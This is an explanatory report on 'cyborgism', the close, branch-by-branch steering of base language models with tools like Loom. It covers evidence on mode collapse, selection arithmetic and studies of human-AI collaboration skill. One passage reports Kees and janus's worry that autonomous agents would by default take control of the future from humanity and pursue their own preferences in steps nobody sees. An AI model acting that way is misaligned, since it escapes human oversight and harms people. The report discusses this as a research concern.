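# Can cyborg-style work with language models spread beyond a few expert users?

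## What is cyborg-style work with a language model?

Cyborg-style work is close, continuous collaboration between a person and a language model, the kind of AI system that underlies ChatGPT. The person, or operator, steers the model's text step by step as the model produces it, using special software and a learned sense of how the model behaves. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus set out the idea in their February 2023 essay *Cyborgism*. They intended it for a small group of users, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

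For example, an operator who wants good objections to an argument might paste it in as if it were a post on a research forum, type the beginning of a comment section underneath, and have the model generate five continuations, instead of asking it for objections directly. Two of the continuations are polite praise, one turns into an unrelated quarrel between commenters, and one contains an objection the operator has heard many times. The last begins a new objection but directs it at the wrong premise. The operator keeps that one, changes three words so that it addresses the right premise, and generates five more continuations from there. After an hour, the operator has a tree of mostly abandoned text and, with luck, one branch worth reading.

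### How a model generates text

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe the loop that turns these probabilities into prose. Software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Because the draw is random, two runs from the same opening soon diverge. Keeping the alternatives as a tree is called branching, and choosing which branch to build on, without writing anything new, is called selection. There is little to select from where the model gives one token a probability above 99%, because forcing a different token tends to produce nonsense. Where the probability is spread over many tokens, the branches can differ and still make sense.

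A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidate tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2, so unlikely tokens turn up more often. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

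A language model has only its training and its context to work from. The context is the text in front of it, including its own earlier output. A mistake in that output makes further mistakes more likely, as Kees and janus point out, because errors tend to occur together in ordinary documents. The operator can also use the context to steer the model, since changing three words at the start of an objection changes the probabilities of everything after them.

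*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at the AI company Anthropic, describes how developers build these systems in two phases. In pre-training, they produce a base model by training it to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. In post-training, they turn it into a tuned model by adjusting it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. Chat is still a form of text continuation, in which the software lays out the user's message as one side of a dialogue and the model completes the other. A base model hasn't been tuned to answer, so it may well continue a question with more questions, since many documents that contain one question contain several.

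For this reason janus calls base models simulators. A base model will continue a physics lecture as readily as a story about a divorce or a forum thread. It can write the words of any character in the text without pursuing an aim of its own across the text. Marks and colleagues, who credit janus among others for this idea, describe the Assistant as one such character, which post-training selects and refines. They are unsure how fully this explains a modern assistant.

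Janus works almost entirely with base models, partly because post-training narrows what a model produces. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured this narrowing in Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model with base and tuned versions. For each of 200 questions, the researchers drew ten answers from each version at temperature 1 and grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Grouping by wording may exaggerate the gap, since ten paraphrases of one answer can count as ten groups, but the base model's answers that the researchers inspected were meaningful.

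Raising the temperature looks like a poor way to restore variety to a tuned model. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), a temperature of 1.5 restored some of a small tuned model's variety but lowered its quality rating by 0.81 points. Choosing an answer by voting across the varied samples recovered only 0.17 points. A person who read the samples and picked one might do better than the vote.

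Kees and janus argue that a company selling a chat assistant has to worry about its worst answers, whereas an operator who reads ten continuations and keeps one cares about the best. Greater variety can make the best continuation much better, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a tuned model's continuations score 6 out of 10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a base model's score 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten will average about 6.8 for the tuned model and 8.1 for the base model. The base model is therefore the better choice if the operator can recognise the best continuation. An operator who picks at random would average 5 with the base model and 6 with the tuned one. Much of the dispute about whether ordinary users can work this way is about whether they can recognise the best continuation.

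### What Kees and janus proposed

Kees and janus define a cyborg as a person who operates a language model with specialised tools, has deep intuitions about its behaviour, and can predict that behaviour well enough for the tools to extend human agency instead of replacing it.

Their standard example of a tool is Loom, the branching interface that janus built for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Using Loom is also supposed to build the intuitions. Each batch of continuations shows a sample of the text that a given context makes likely, and after enough batches the operator has a feel for which openings lead where. Kees and janus compare prompting a model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys physical laws, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop. A good operator can write a prompt that sends the text in the intended direction, and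 knows how much to let the model write before stepping in.

Some parts of the definition of a cyborg are easier to test than others. Anyone can check whether a person uses a branching tool, but deep intuition is much harder to observe. The essay requires only that the operator be able to predict the model "on some level", which could mean almost anything. Kees and janus don't offer a way to measure this, but researchers could, for instance, have operators guess which of two openings will more often produce a given kind of text.

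Kees and janus insisted that the human supply the goals because they worried about agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems, with people mainly overseeing the work. Kees and janus objected that a base model makes a bad research assistant because it does not stick to a goal, loses track of long documents, does not keep track of present circumstances and behaves erratically. Developers could fix each of these faults, but the same fixes would give the model what it lacks to be a powerful autonomous agent, and Kees and janus expected such agents, by default, to end up taking control of the future away from humanity. They held much the same view of systems that only follow orders or only answer questions, because a good one would need nearly all the same abilities.

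They proposed instead to leave the model as it is and have the person provide what it lacks. Some of the model's faults then become useful. Small changes can divert it, which makes it easy to steer. It starts from a fresh context, so it can offer a new view of a problem that a person has worked on for too long. It has no settled character, so it can argue from a premise that its operator finds absurd.

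Kees and janus hoped that alignment researchers could get useful work out of language models without helping to build agents, but developers have built agents anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes agents with memory, web browsers and control of a computer as increasingly common across industries. This part of the argument is now weaker, because abstaining from agents does little to delay them. The spread of agents does not undermine the claim about method, that a person who steers a model closely can get things out of it that delegation does not deliver. That claim also does not depend on any view about human extinction.

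In the essay, Kees and janus asked for more tools like Loom, which let a person and a base model exchange a lot of information quickly. They also wanted alignment researchers to practice with these tools until they could steer a model precisely without losing sight of the research problem. Kees and janus did not ask for a popular product or argue that cyborg-style work should spread widely. They feared that the same methods would help people who build dangerous AI, so they considered avoiding public demonstrations and any tool that would be useful straight out of the box.

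In 2023, the evidence for cyborg-style work came from enthusiasts' own reports. Kees and janus themselves called much of it "anecdotal" and accepted that the whole approach might not work. The fullest account is an appendix in which janus describes about six months of intensive work with GPT-3 and reports surprisingly precise control over its text. Janus also says that GPT-3 had not massively helped with alignment research directly, and that the gains were indirect, chiefly a better understanding of how such models behave. Reynolds and McDonell report that five people tested an early branching interface, and three of them described a creative freedom they had not imagined before. These reports can show that the practice suited the enthusiasts, but neither source compares these users with anyone who did the same work by other means, so we cannot tell how much of the result came from the method.

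### Chat, centaurs and delegation

Cyborg-style work differs from other uses of AI mainly in how much the model does between human decisions. In janus's practice, the model usually writes no more than a paragraph before the human makes another decision, while in ordinary chat it writes a whole reply. A chat user can steer the conversation in a new direction, but normally sees one answer at a time and does not edit it.

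A user can hand an agent a whole project, stating the goal and inspecting the outcome while the agent decides everything in between. This troubled Kees and janus, who thought the agent's preferences would influence the work at each intermediate step, where nobody could see them.

Unlike cyborg-style work, "centaur" work keeps a clear line between the person's tasks and the machine's. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who helped run an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group, uses the term this way in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023). Mollick, for example, chooses the statistical technique for an analysis and leaves the graphs to the AI. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked a model how to calculate a market's growth rate, then applied the formula in Excel. A centaur needs to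 know which tasks the model does well, but has little use for knowing how a change to the last paragraph will change the model's next one, which is most of an operator's job.

### Three meanings of "cyborg"

Mollick also uses the word "cyborg" in his article, seven months after Kees and janus did, but more loosely. His cyborgs intertwine their efforts with the AI's, for example by starting a sentence for it to finish, as janus also does. But Mollick says that becoming a cyborg "is not hard" and only takes using AI enough at work, whereas Kees and janus wanted to train researchers for it. Mollick's version involves no branching tool or base model, and doesn't require anyone to predict anything.

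Later research on the consultants kept the looser meaning. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) class 60% of 244 consultants as cyborgs because they went back and forth continuously with GPT-4, a tuned model, while solving one business problem. Candelon and colleagues say these cyborgs decided what needed doing but gave the AI significant control over how to do it. Walsh describes them as sometimes letting the tool lead in *3 ways to use AI*, an account of the same study for MIT Sloan. This comes close to contradicting the 2023 definition by Kees and janus, under which a system fails to be a cyborg if the human is not the only one steering.

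*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small study, uses "cyborg" in another sense. It sorted 42 people who had forecast with AI into styles after the fact, and called nine of them cyborgs because they and the model took turns reasoning and complemented each other. Ming's notes suggest that the people explored what events might intervene or what the market had missed, while the model handled the parts that relied on data. Mollick might have called some of them centaurs because they divided the work this way.

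The 60% among consultants and the 21% among forecasters therefore measure different things, and neither is an estimate of how many people meet the 2023 definition. Someone could meet the looser definitions on their first afternoon with a chatbot. These studies are still useful because they have participants, tasks and scores, which the 2023 essay lacks. But they are evidence about expert operators only to the extent that lively conversation with a tuned model draws on the same abilities as fine steering of a base model.

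### Four questions about spread

Whether cyborg-style work can spread beyond a few experts depends on four questions that researchers can test separately.

It is unclear whether cyborg-style work takes a distinct skill. Janus may simply be a gifted writer and thinker who would have done well with any tool. To find out, researchers have to estimate how well people do a task with AI (their collaborative ability) separately from how well they do it alone (their solo ability). If people rank in the same order on both, a distinct skill would explain little about who works well with AI.

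To measure how common cyborg-style work is, researchers would need to count the people who can steer and predict a model without having been taught, not just those who exchange many messages with one. If one untrained person in five already has this skill, spreading it is a different problem than if it takes hundreds of hours to learn.

Self-taught experts are weak evidence that people can learn cyborg-style work or that designers can build it into tools, because the people who persist for hundreds of hours may be the ones with a talent for it. Better evidence would come from giving training or a new interface to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who got neither. Teaching and tools might also fail separately. For example, an interface can show anyone ten continuations, but a user who doesn't know enough about the task may still keep the wrong one.

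Whether the skill stays worth having may depend on how much it speeds up work and whether it makes new kinds of thinking possible. One reader of *Cyborgism* raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a job gets when only part of it is sped up. If a model can do a share p of the work instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. The limit is a factor of two with half the work delegated, and ten with 90%. An operator who reads every branch keeps p low, and another reader expected cyborg-style work to speed up research by less than 50%, far less than agents would. However, the law assumes that the job stays the same. Kees and janus conceded that doing existing work faster would "only buy us so much" and put their hopes in kinds of thinking that people could not do before. If they are right, the test is whether operators produce ideas that neither a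 person nor an agent comes up with alone, rather than how fast they work.

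## How does a skilled operator steer a model?

A skilled operator steers mainly by choosing among the model's continuations, and may write very little. Janus, who describes the method in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, came to it in the summer of 2020 while playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure that was then the only public way to use GPT-3.

At first, janus had little control over the text, and simulations of historical periods soon turned into science fiction or psychological horror. The historical figures often kept their personalities, partly because janus regenerated, cut short or edited any continuation that spoiled them.

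The game made this slow, since each retry took about 15 seconds. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, points out that the player also saw only one branch of the tree at a time. Janus copied the other branches into linked documents, which soon became unmanageable, and then built a web app that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations of the same text at once. The writing improved because janus could now compare more continuations, and perhaps also because janus had become better at choosing. The improvement was so sharp that janus at times almost believed the game's makers had upgraded the model, though they hadn't.

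### From premise to branch

Janus begins with a premise, usually a fictional one. To explore an idea about AI alignment, janus puts it into a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotations, and lets the model continue the document.

Next, janus generates and reads continuations until one is good enough. This often takes fewer than five but can take more than 100. If a share p of all continuations would pass, finding one takes 1/p attempts on average, so an average below five means that more than one in five met janus's standard. At a point that took 100, perhaps one in a hundred did.

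Janus then picks a continuation and decides where to branch again, usually at most a paragraph later. The choice affects the story's content as well as its quality. If some continuations make a character suspicious and others make her trusting, the operator decides which she is by picking one, and everything generated afterwards has to fit.

When janus writes anything, it is often only the first half of a sentence or a single word. The text doesn't mark where janus stopped and the model began. Janus says they write so little because small interventions give enough control and because many of the texts are in styles they find hard to write without spoiling them.

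An operator can also reuse old texts as prompts. Janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch is about 300 pages, far more than GPT-3 could take in at once. Janus can return to any point in the tree, change the text and generate from there. For instance, a page on which a simulated researcher argues well can serve as the opening for another argument.

The essay *language ex machina* shows how much an operator can do by selecting among a model's outputs. The operator gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, only a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that opens a quotation. The model generated the essay from there, while the operator chose branches on Loom and made occasional small edits. The operator warns that not everything in it is true and that most of its links lead nowhere. Readers see only the branch the operator kept, so they cannot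 tell how much worse the discarded ones were.

### How much a choice can do

Information theory gives a limit on how much an operator can steer a model by choosing among its continuations. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 2.3 bits for five options, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred. An operator who reads a hundred continuations instead of five therefore reads twenty times as much but can convey less than three times as many bits.

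Making several small choices takes much less reading than making one large choice that conveys the same amount of information. Someone who chooses among five continuations five times in a row reads 25 paragraphs and conveys up to 11.6 bits. Conveying as much in a single choice would require 3,125 options. This may be why janus branches within a paragraph instead of generating whole pages and picking the best. Branching this often works only if the operator can recognise at each step which continuation is heading the right way. In a detective story whose solution has to explain every clue, it may be hard to tell from a promising third paragraph whether the solution will succeed.

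Writing a few words can take even less effort. If the model gives a word a probability of one in a thousand, an operator will need about a thousand continuations on average before it appears, but can type it in a second. Typing a fragment is therefore most useful when none of the continuations is close to what the operator intended.

Janus ran into this limit in practice, and reports being able to control any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once. The model filled in the rest. In one story, janus steered towards a revelation about how the text was being produced, and the model wrote an operating manual for a fictional device called the Loom of Time. Janus hadn't planned the manual or the plot around it.

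These limits concern how much of the text the operator determines, not how good it is. For example, if the quality of the continuations follows a bell curve, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51.

An operator gets the whole of that gain only by always picking the best one. Let r be the correlation between the operator's ratings and true quality, so that r = 1 means perfect judgement and r = 0 means guessing. If ratings and quality both follow bell curves, a continuation that the operator rates one standard deviation above average is really only r standard deviations above average. The expected gain is therefore r times the figure for a perfect judge:

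| | 5 continuations | 10 continuations | 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge (r = 1) | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Good judge (r = 0.9) | 1.05 | 1.38 | 2.26 |
| Poor judge (r = 0.3) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Reading time at 20 seconds each | 1 min 40 s | 3 min 20 s | 33 min 20 s |

A good judge who reads five continuations does better than a poor judge who reads a hundred. The poor judge would have to read roughly 2,500 to do as well, which would take nearly 14 hours for one paragraph. The table also assumes that people judge the hundredth continuation as carefully as the first, which is optimistic.

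Poor judges are also likely to be pleased with the result. By their own ratings, the continuation they pick from a hundred is 2.51 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only 0.75 above. This gap grows as they read more continuations. An operator's delight in a curated text, including janus's, is therefore weak evidence that the text is good.

### What Loom makes easier

Loom stores each stretch of text as a node in a tree, with its continuations as the node's children. The operator can read everything from the root to the current node as an ordinary document, or view the tree itself and jump to any branch.

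The feature list socketteer published with the code for *loom* covers every step of janus's procedure. One key generates any number of children. The operator can split a node in the middle to keep two good sentences and branch before the third, or save an edit as a new sibling node so the original stays available. Bookmarks and a search function help with trees too large to browse. The operator can attach hidden memory to a node to give the model information about earlier events that no longer fit in its context.

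Some features show the model's probabilities directly. The operator can select a token and step through its alternatives. A diagram shows possible continuations as blocks, with taller blocks for likelier text, and clicking a block shows what might follow it. These features let the operator check whether there are meaningfully different options before reading them.

Reynolds and McDonell describe a way to automate part of this check, which they call adaptive branching. The software draws different tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, then starts a branch from each. With a threshold of 90%, it will usually start one branch where a single token has a probability of 97%, and at least four where four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The tree then divides where the text could plausibly go several ways, instead of after every fifty tokens.

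Reynolds and McDonell also found that an interface can make people too passive. When their tool made it easy to generate text but awkward to change it, users relied almost entirely on what the model produced. This could be fun, and the stories were still coherent, but the designers wanted the user and the model to influence each other. They added notes that sit outside the tree, and they let users connect separate branches to the same later scene, which the software would never do by itself. It would take experiments with ordinary users to learn whether such tools help people who lack janus's experience.

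Operators also have to decide how many continuations to read at each choice. One approach, used in 2023 by a team practising with Loom-type tools at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, was to generate five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels down, because early choices affect everything below them. An operator who generated ten one-paragraph continuations at each of twenty choices would have to read 200 paragraphs. Generating ten at the first four choices and two at the rest would reduce that to 72. If a promising branch became dull, the operator could increase the number again or raise the temperature, which the team mostly kept between 0.5 and just above 1.

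### Why operators prefer base models

The same arithmetic shows how good a judge an operator must be to benefit from a base model's variety. If the continuations have mean quality μ and standard deviation σ, and a perfect judge's best of N lies m standard deviations above the mean, the operator can expect a quality of μ + r × m × σ. For the two invented models compared earlier (tuned: mean 6, standard deviation 0.5; base: mean 5, standard deviation 2), the base model is the better choice only if r is above about 0.43 with ten continuations, or about 0.57 with five.

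Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) describes a model whose outputs lack this variety. Janus asked text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, whether bugs are real. At temperature 1 it kept producing nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer to the question, and gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. The base model's answers varied widely. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the tuned model also favoured one number, often 97.

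The usual ways of steering did little. Janus rewrote part of the reply to say that some people believed in bugs because they mistook shadows for substance, then let the model continue with the most likely tokens. The model worked the new sentence in but ended with the same final sentence as before, word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became gibberish. The sensible alternatives had become almost as improbable as nonsense, so a higher temperature made both more likely. The page *mode collapse* on Gwern's website notes that losing these alternatives also makes it harder to find a correct answer by sampling many attempts, so the problem extends beyond creative writing.

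These were one operator's observations of one model, but controlled comparisons support them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. In one test, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent who could see its probabilities searched the most likely spot. The larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for perfectly random play. Its tuned versions escaped between 31% and 53%. In a small contest with human judges, the base models also wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models tended to write pleasant ones.

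Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, came closer to what an operator does. They had a 32-billion-parameter base model, and the versions of it produced by each of three stages of post-training, write five continuations of the same short-story openings. Variance in style among the five continuations fell to 83% of the base model's after the first stage and to about 40% after the later two. A variance of 40% corresponds to a standard deviation of 63%, so if quality varied in step with style, an operator would gain a little under two-thirds as much as with the base model from the same amount of reading.

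Much of the base model's variety was of little use, however, and an operator has to discard a lot of melodrama. The model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as that of the human authors in *The New Yorker*. About 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% of theirs. Post-training overshot the human level, and after all three stages the share was about 7.5%.

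Base models don't always provide variety, either. For *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West had three small base models complete metaphors on five topics. When the prompt only announced a metaphor about time and began it, the completions compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt first included a cheerful, assistant-style line, 87% of one model's metaphors compared time to a river. Including three familiar metaphors in the prompt also made the completions more alike, while stranger examples made them somewhat less alike. An operator who begins a prompt in a chatbot's style, or with clichés, can therefore lose most of the variety a base model is supposed to offer.

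Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly exposes and amplifies a sameness that models acquire in pre-training. They tuned one base model on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The tuned model still compared time to a river in 48% of cases and did not learn the sandwich metaphor. It needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it. The experiment covered only five topics and used a small training set, so commercial tuning on far more data may well do more than amplify the sameness from pre-training.

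It is also unclear which kind of tuning reduces variety the most. Janus had blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, but later learned that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that this model, which OpenAI had tuned on examples of good answers, lost more variety than models trained with RLHF, and that some of those varied more than base models. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the largest drop came after tuning on examples. Tuned models can be much less varied, but an operator can't tell how varied one will be from the name of the training method.

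Tuned models can also do better than base models when output is judged on quality as well as variety. Fortier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shypula and others that found this for models tuned on people's preferences. Janus, who recommends code-davinci-002 for original ideas, warns that it needs more creative prompting and more curation than a tuned model. The AI Safety Camp team suggested using both, with a base model to produce many directions and a tuned one to develop the best of them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes a way for software to combine the two kinds during generation. All these uses of base models require access to a good one, which has become a problem.

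### Why fiction is easier than technical work

A model that builds on its own output tends to drift. This often does no harm in fiction, where a lighthouse keeper can suddenly mention a brother and the brother can become part of the plot. But a proof that relies on an unstated assumption is broken, and the model is then continuing a document that contains bad mathematics.

The AI Safety Camp team called these two kinds of work variance-friendly and variance-hostile. They considered most technical alignment research variance-hostile, and thought moral philosophy might fall in between, because a researcher can learn from several rough answers to the same question. The line isn't strict, since one clumsy paragraph can also ruin a story by making the text resemble the work of a bad writer.

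Choosing among a model's continuations helps a lot to keep a story coherent. The users whom Reynolds and McDonell observed found it surprisingly easy to keep long stories consistent, even after the early chapters had dropped out of GPT-3's context. A scene usually implies much of what came before it, so some continuations will fit the missing chapters. The operator can pick one of those, because most people can recognise a continuation that contradicts a story they have been writing for a week.

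Errors in technical text are harder to see because a false step can read just as well as a true one. Generating more branches won't help an operator who can't tell which ones are wrong. If an operator misses an error in 5% of the paragraphs they keep, the chance that a twenty-paragraph text is free of errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Janus's use fits this pattern. Janus worked mainly on open-ended exploration, often deliberately used the model's inventions, and found GPT-3 too weak to help much with formalising ideas. Janus's success is therefore evidence about work that suits the method, and it would be a mistake to expect the same control over a proof or a legal contract.

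### What six months of practice produced

Janus spent hours a day with GPT-3 for about six months, or roughly 550 hours in total if it was three hours a day. Janus says this took no discipline because it was so enjoyable, though other users have warned that operators this absorbed can lose sleep. We can't tell from this how long someone who enjoyed it less would need to learn the skill, or whether Janus learned most of it in the first fifty hours.

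The results included drafts of forum posts written from outlines, simulated comment sections for those drafts, and criticism from simulated alignment researchers. Janus also used the model to explore new concepts and proposals for training AI systems. A running joke was that when a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already generated it for janus days or months earlier. This is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone with thousands of pages of generated ideas will find some that match a collaborator's. The matches would be stronger evidence if janus had picked out those ideas as promising before the collaborator raised them.

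The direct help with alignment research was modest, but janus claims to have learned a great deal about language models. In 2020, about two years before chain-of-thought prompting became widely known, janus wrote about the technique, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Other heavy GPT-3 users had noticed it too, which suggests that many hours of close attention were enough to find it, even without janus's particular talents.

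Janus has been better at describing how models behave than at explaining why. Janus suspected an upgrade to AI Dungeon that had not happened. Janus also spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF had caused text-davinci-002's odd behaviour, and nobody corrected the mistake. The observations of behaviour proved accurate, and they may be all an operator needs for steering, since a person can predict that a model will return to the same sentence without knowing how its developers trained it.

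### The parts of the skill

Janus's account suggests at least five abilities, each of which researchers could test separately:

- Framing is choosing an opening that makes useful text likely. Researchers could give experts' and beginners' openings to the same model and have independent judges rate the continuations.
- Predicting is knowing roughly what the model will do next, including how much its continuations will vary and how soon they will leave the subject.
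- Judging is recognising the best continuation. The measure is r, the correlation between the operator's ratings and a reliable assessment of quality.
- Knowing when to intervene means deciding whether to generate more, go back to an earlier branch, type a word or let the model run on.
- Noticing drift means catching the point at which a text has begun to leave its premise, its purpose or the facts, while it still reads well.

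Good framing can raise both the average quality (μ) and the variety (σ) in the formula μ + r × m × σ, and good judgement raises r. An operator who predicts well and intervenes at the right moment needs fewer continuations to get the same result. Framing and predicting seem to depend mostly on knowing the model. Judging a technical argument, or noticing where it goes wrong, depends at least as much on knowing the subject as on knowing the model, and hundreds of hours on Loom may not teach the subject.

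## Is working well with a model a skill of its own?

The main evidence that working well with a model is a skill of its own comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions both alone and with a chatbot. The paper analyses 11,008 answers to 396 questions. It concludes that working well with AI is an ability distinct from solving problems alone, and that people with more of this ability are better at working out what information the AI has. The evidence for a distinct ability is fairly good, though the ability is probably less distinct than the paper's main estimate suggests. The evidence about where the ability comes from is weaker.

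### One ability or two?

The answers came from an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman in *ChatBench* (2025). They recruited workers online in the United States and gave each person questions from one subject (mathematics, physics or moral reasoning). Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The task took about 25 minutes and paid five dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer. Participants could not copy and paste a question into the chat, so they had to retype or describe it.

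Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model gives each person a solo ability, θ, and a collaborative ability, κ. Each question has a difficulty, β, and an adjustment, γ, for how much harder or easier it becomes when people have the AI:

- Alone: log-odds of a correct answer = θ − β
- With the AI: log-odds of a correct answer = κ − (β + γ)

Log-odds are another way to write a probability. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of being right, 1 means about 73%, and −1 means about 27%. Suppose someone with θ = 0.5 faces a question with β = 1. Alone, their log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a 38% chance. If their κ is 1.5 and the AI makes the question easier by 0.5 (γ = −0.5), their log-odds with the AI are 1.5 − (1 − 0.5) = 1, a 73% chance.

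Because many people answered each question, the statistical model can distinguish a weak participant from one who drew hard questions. Three solo answers are still too few to measure one person's ability precisely, so the model pulls each estimate towards the group average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about how the abilities vary across the group, not about individuals.

Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, after allowing for differences between people and between questions. In their 2025 version, they had reported gains of 29 and 23 points for the same models, so the estimated gain depends noticeably on the method of analysis.

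To test whether one ability per person is enough, Riedl and Weidmann compared their two-ability model with a one-ability model. They checked how much probability each model assigned to answers left out of the fit. The two-ability model did better by 50.9 on a logarithmic scale, about five times the standard error. This is strong evidence that one number can't describe both kinds of performance, but it is not yet evidence of a second skill, because two numbers per person could also fit better than one if the AI halved the advantage of being good at the subject.

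The correlation between solo and collaborative ability is more informative. Its square is the share of the variance in collaborative ability that solo ability predicts. The main estimate of the correlation is 0.34, which leaves 88% of the variance unpredicted. Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, the estimate is 0.64, which leaves 59%. Riedl and Weidmann use the top of the range around that second estimate, 0.79, and say that at least 38% of the variance is not predictable from solo ability.

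Some of that unpredicted variance may have nothing to do with AI. The people with six solo questions answered them in two rounds, without a chatbot in either. Their abilities in the two rounds correlated at 0.82, even after the model allowed for measurement noise, so about a third of the variance in one round could not be predicted from the other. The 59% should be compared with that third, and the ranges around the two correlations overlap (0.61 to 0.98 without AI, 0.48 to 0.79 with it). A separate collaborative ability is still the most likely explanation, but 88% looks far too high.

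The experiment also can't show how far the ability carries over, because each person worked on one subject with one chatbot in one sitting. Someone who did well with GPT-4o on physics might do badly with another model on ethics, or do badly the following week, and an ability that didn't carry over would hardly count as a skill.

The people who did worst alone gained the most from having the AI, and the variance in ability shrank by about 59%. This is mostly because they had more wrong answers to fix. In simulations from the fitted model, GPT-4o corrected about 70% of the answers that the weakest third of people would have got wrong alone, and about 72% for the strongest third. In both groups, it spoiled about 15% of the answers that people would have got right alone. Strong performers had little room to improve, and a multiple-choice answer can't be better than correct.

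Riedl and Weidmann also fitted an extended statistical model that separates the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability. One unit of solo ability added 1.00 to the log-odds of a correct answer when people worked alone, but only 0.46 when they had the AI. Collaborative skill added 0.65 per standard deviation, and more on questions that the AI usually got right. Good collaborators therefore seem to help more by getting the AI to do what it already can than by making up for its failures. This is tentative, because the extended model predicted answers only slightly better than a simpler one.

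### Did people do more than copy the AI?

Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy the chatbot, because they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. If they had only copied it, "collaborative ability" might be little more than willingness to take advice. Having the AI raised their log-odds of answering correctly by 0.80 on the questions it could not solve alone and by 1.40 on those it could. People who gained more on one set of questions also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80.

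The trouble is how Riedl and Weidmann decided what the AI could not solve. They used tests in which the model had to answer with a single letter and had no room to work anything out. In the chat, it could write out its reasoning first. Chang and colleagues also tested both models in free text, and for GPT-4o the difference was large in mathematics:

| | Person alone | GPT-4o alone, one letter | GPT-4o alone, free text | Person with GPT-4o |
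|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral reasoning | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |

Across all 396 questions, GPT-4o got 71% right when it had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, and 87% when it could answer in free text. People who went straight to the chat with GPT-4o got about 78%. They outperformed only the version that wasn't allowed to reason, although Riedl and Weidmann report more generally that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Most people would have scored higher by giving GPT-4o the full question and accepting its reply.

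Llama alone scored 39% when it answered with one letter and 64% when it answered in free text, while people using Llama scored about 69%. Nearly all of their lead over Llama's free-text score came from the moral questions, where people were already far better than Llama. On the other subjects, people with Llama scored 69% and Llama alone scored 68%. People who had to try each question themselves before opening the chat scored slightly higher, at 72%.

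The chatbot could therefore solve many of the "unsolvable" questions when it was allowed to reason, and a person could do better on them by copying its answers. Chang and colleagues examined this in a pilot and found that the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of the 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to the right one.

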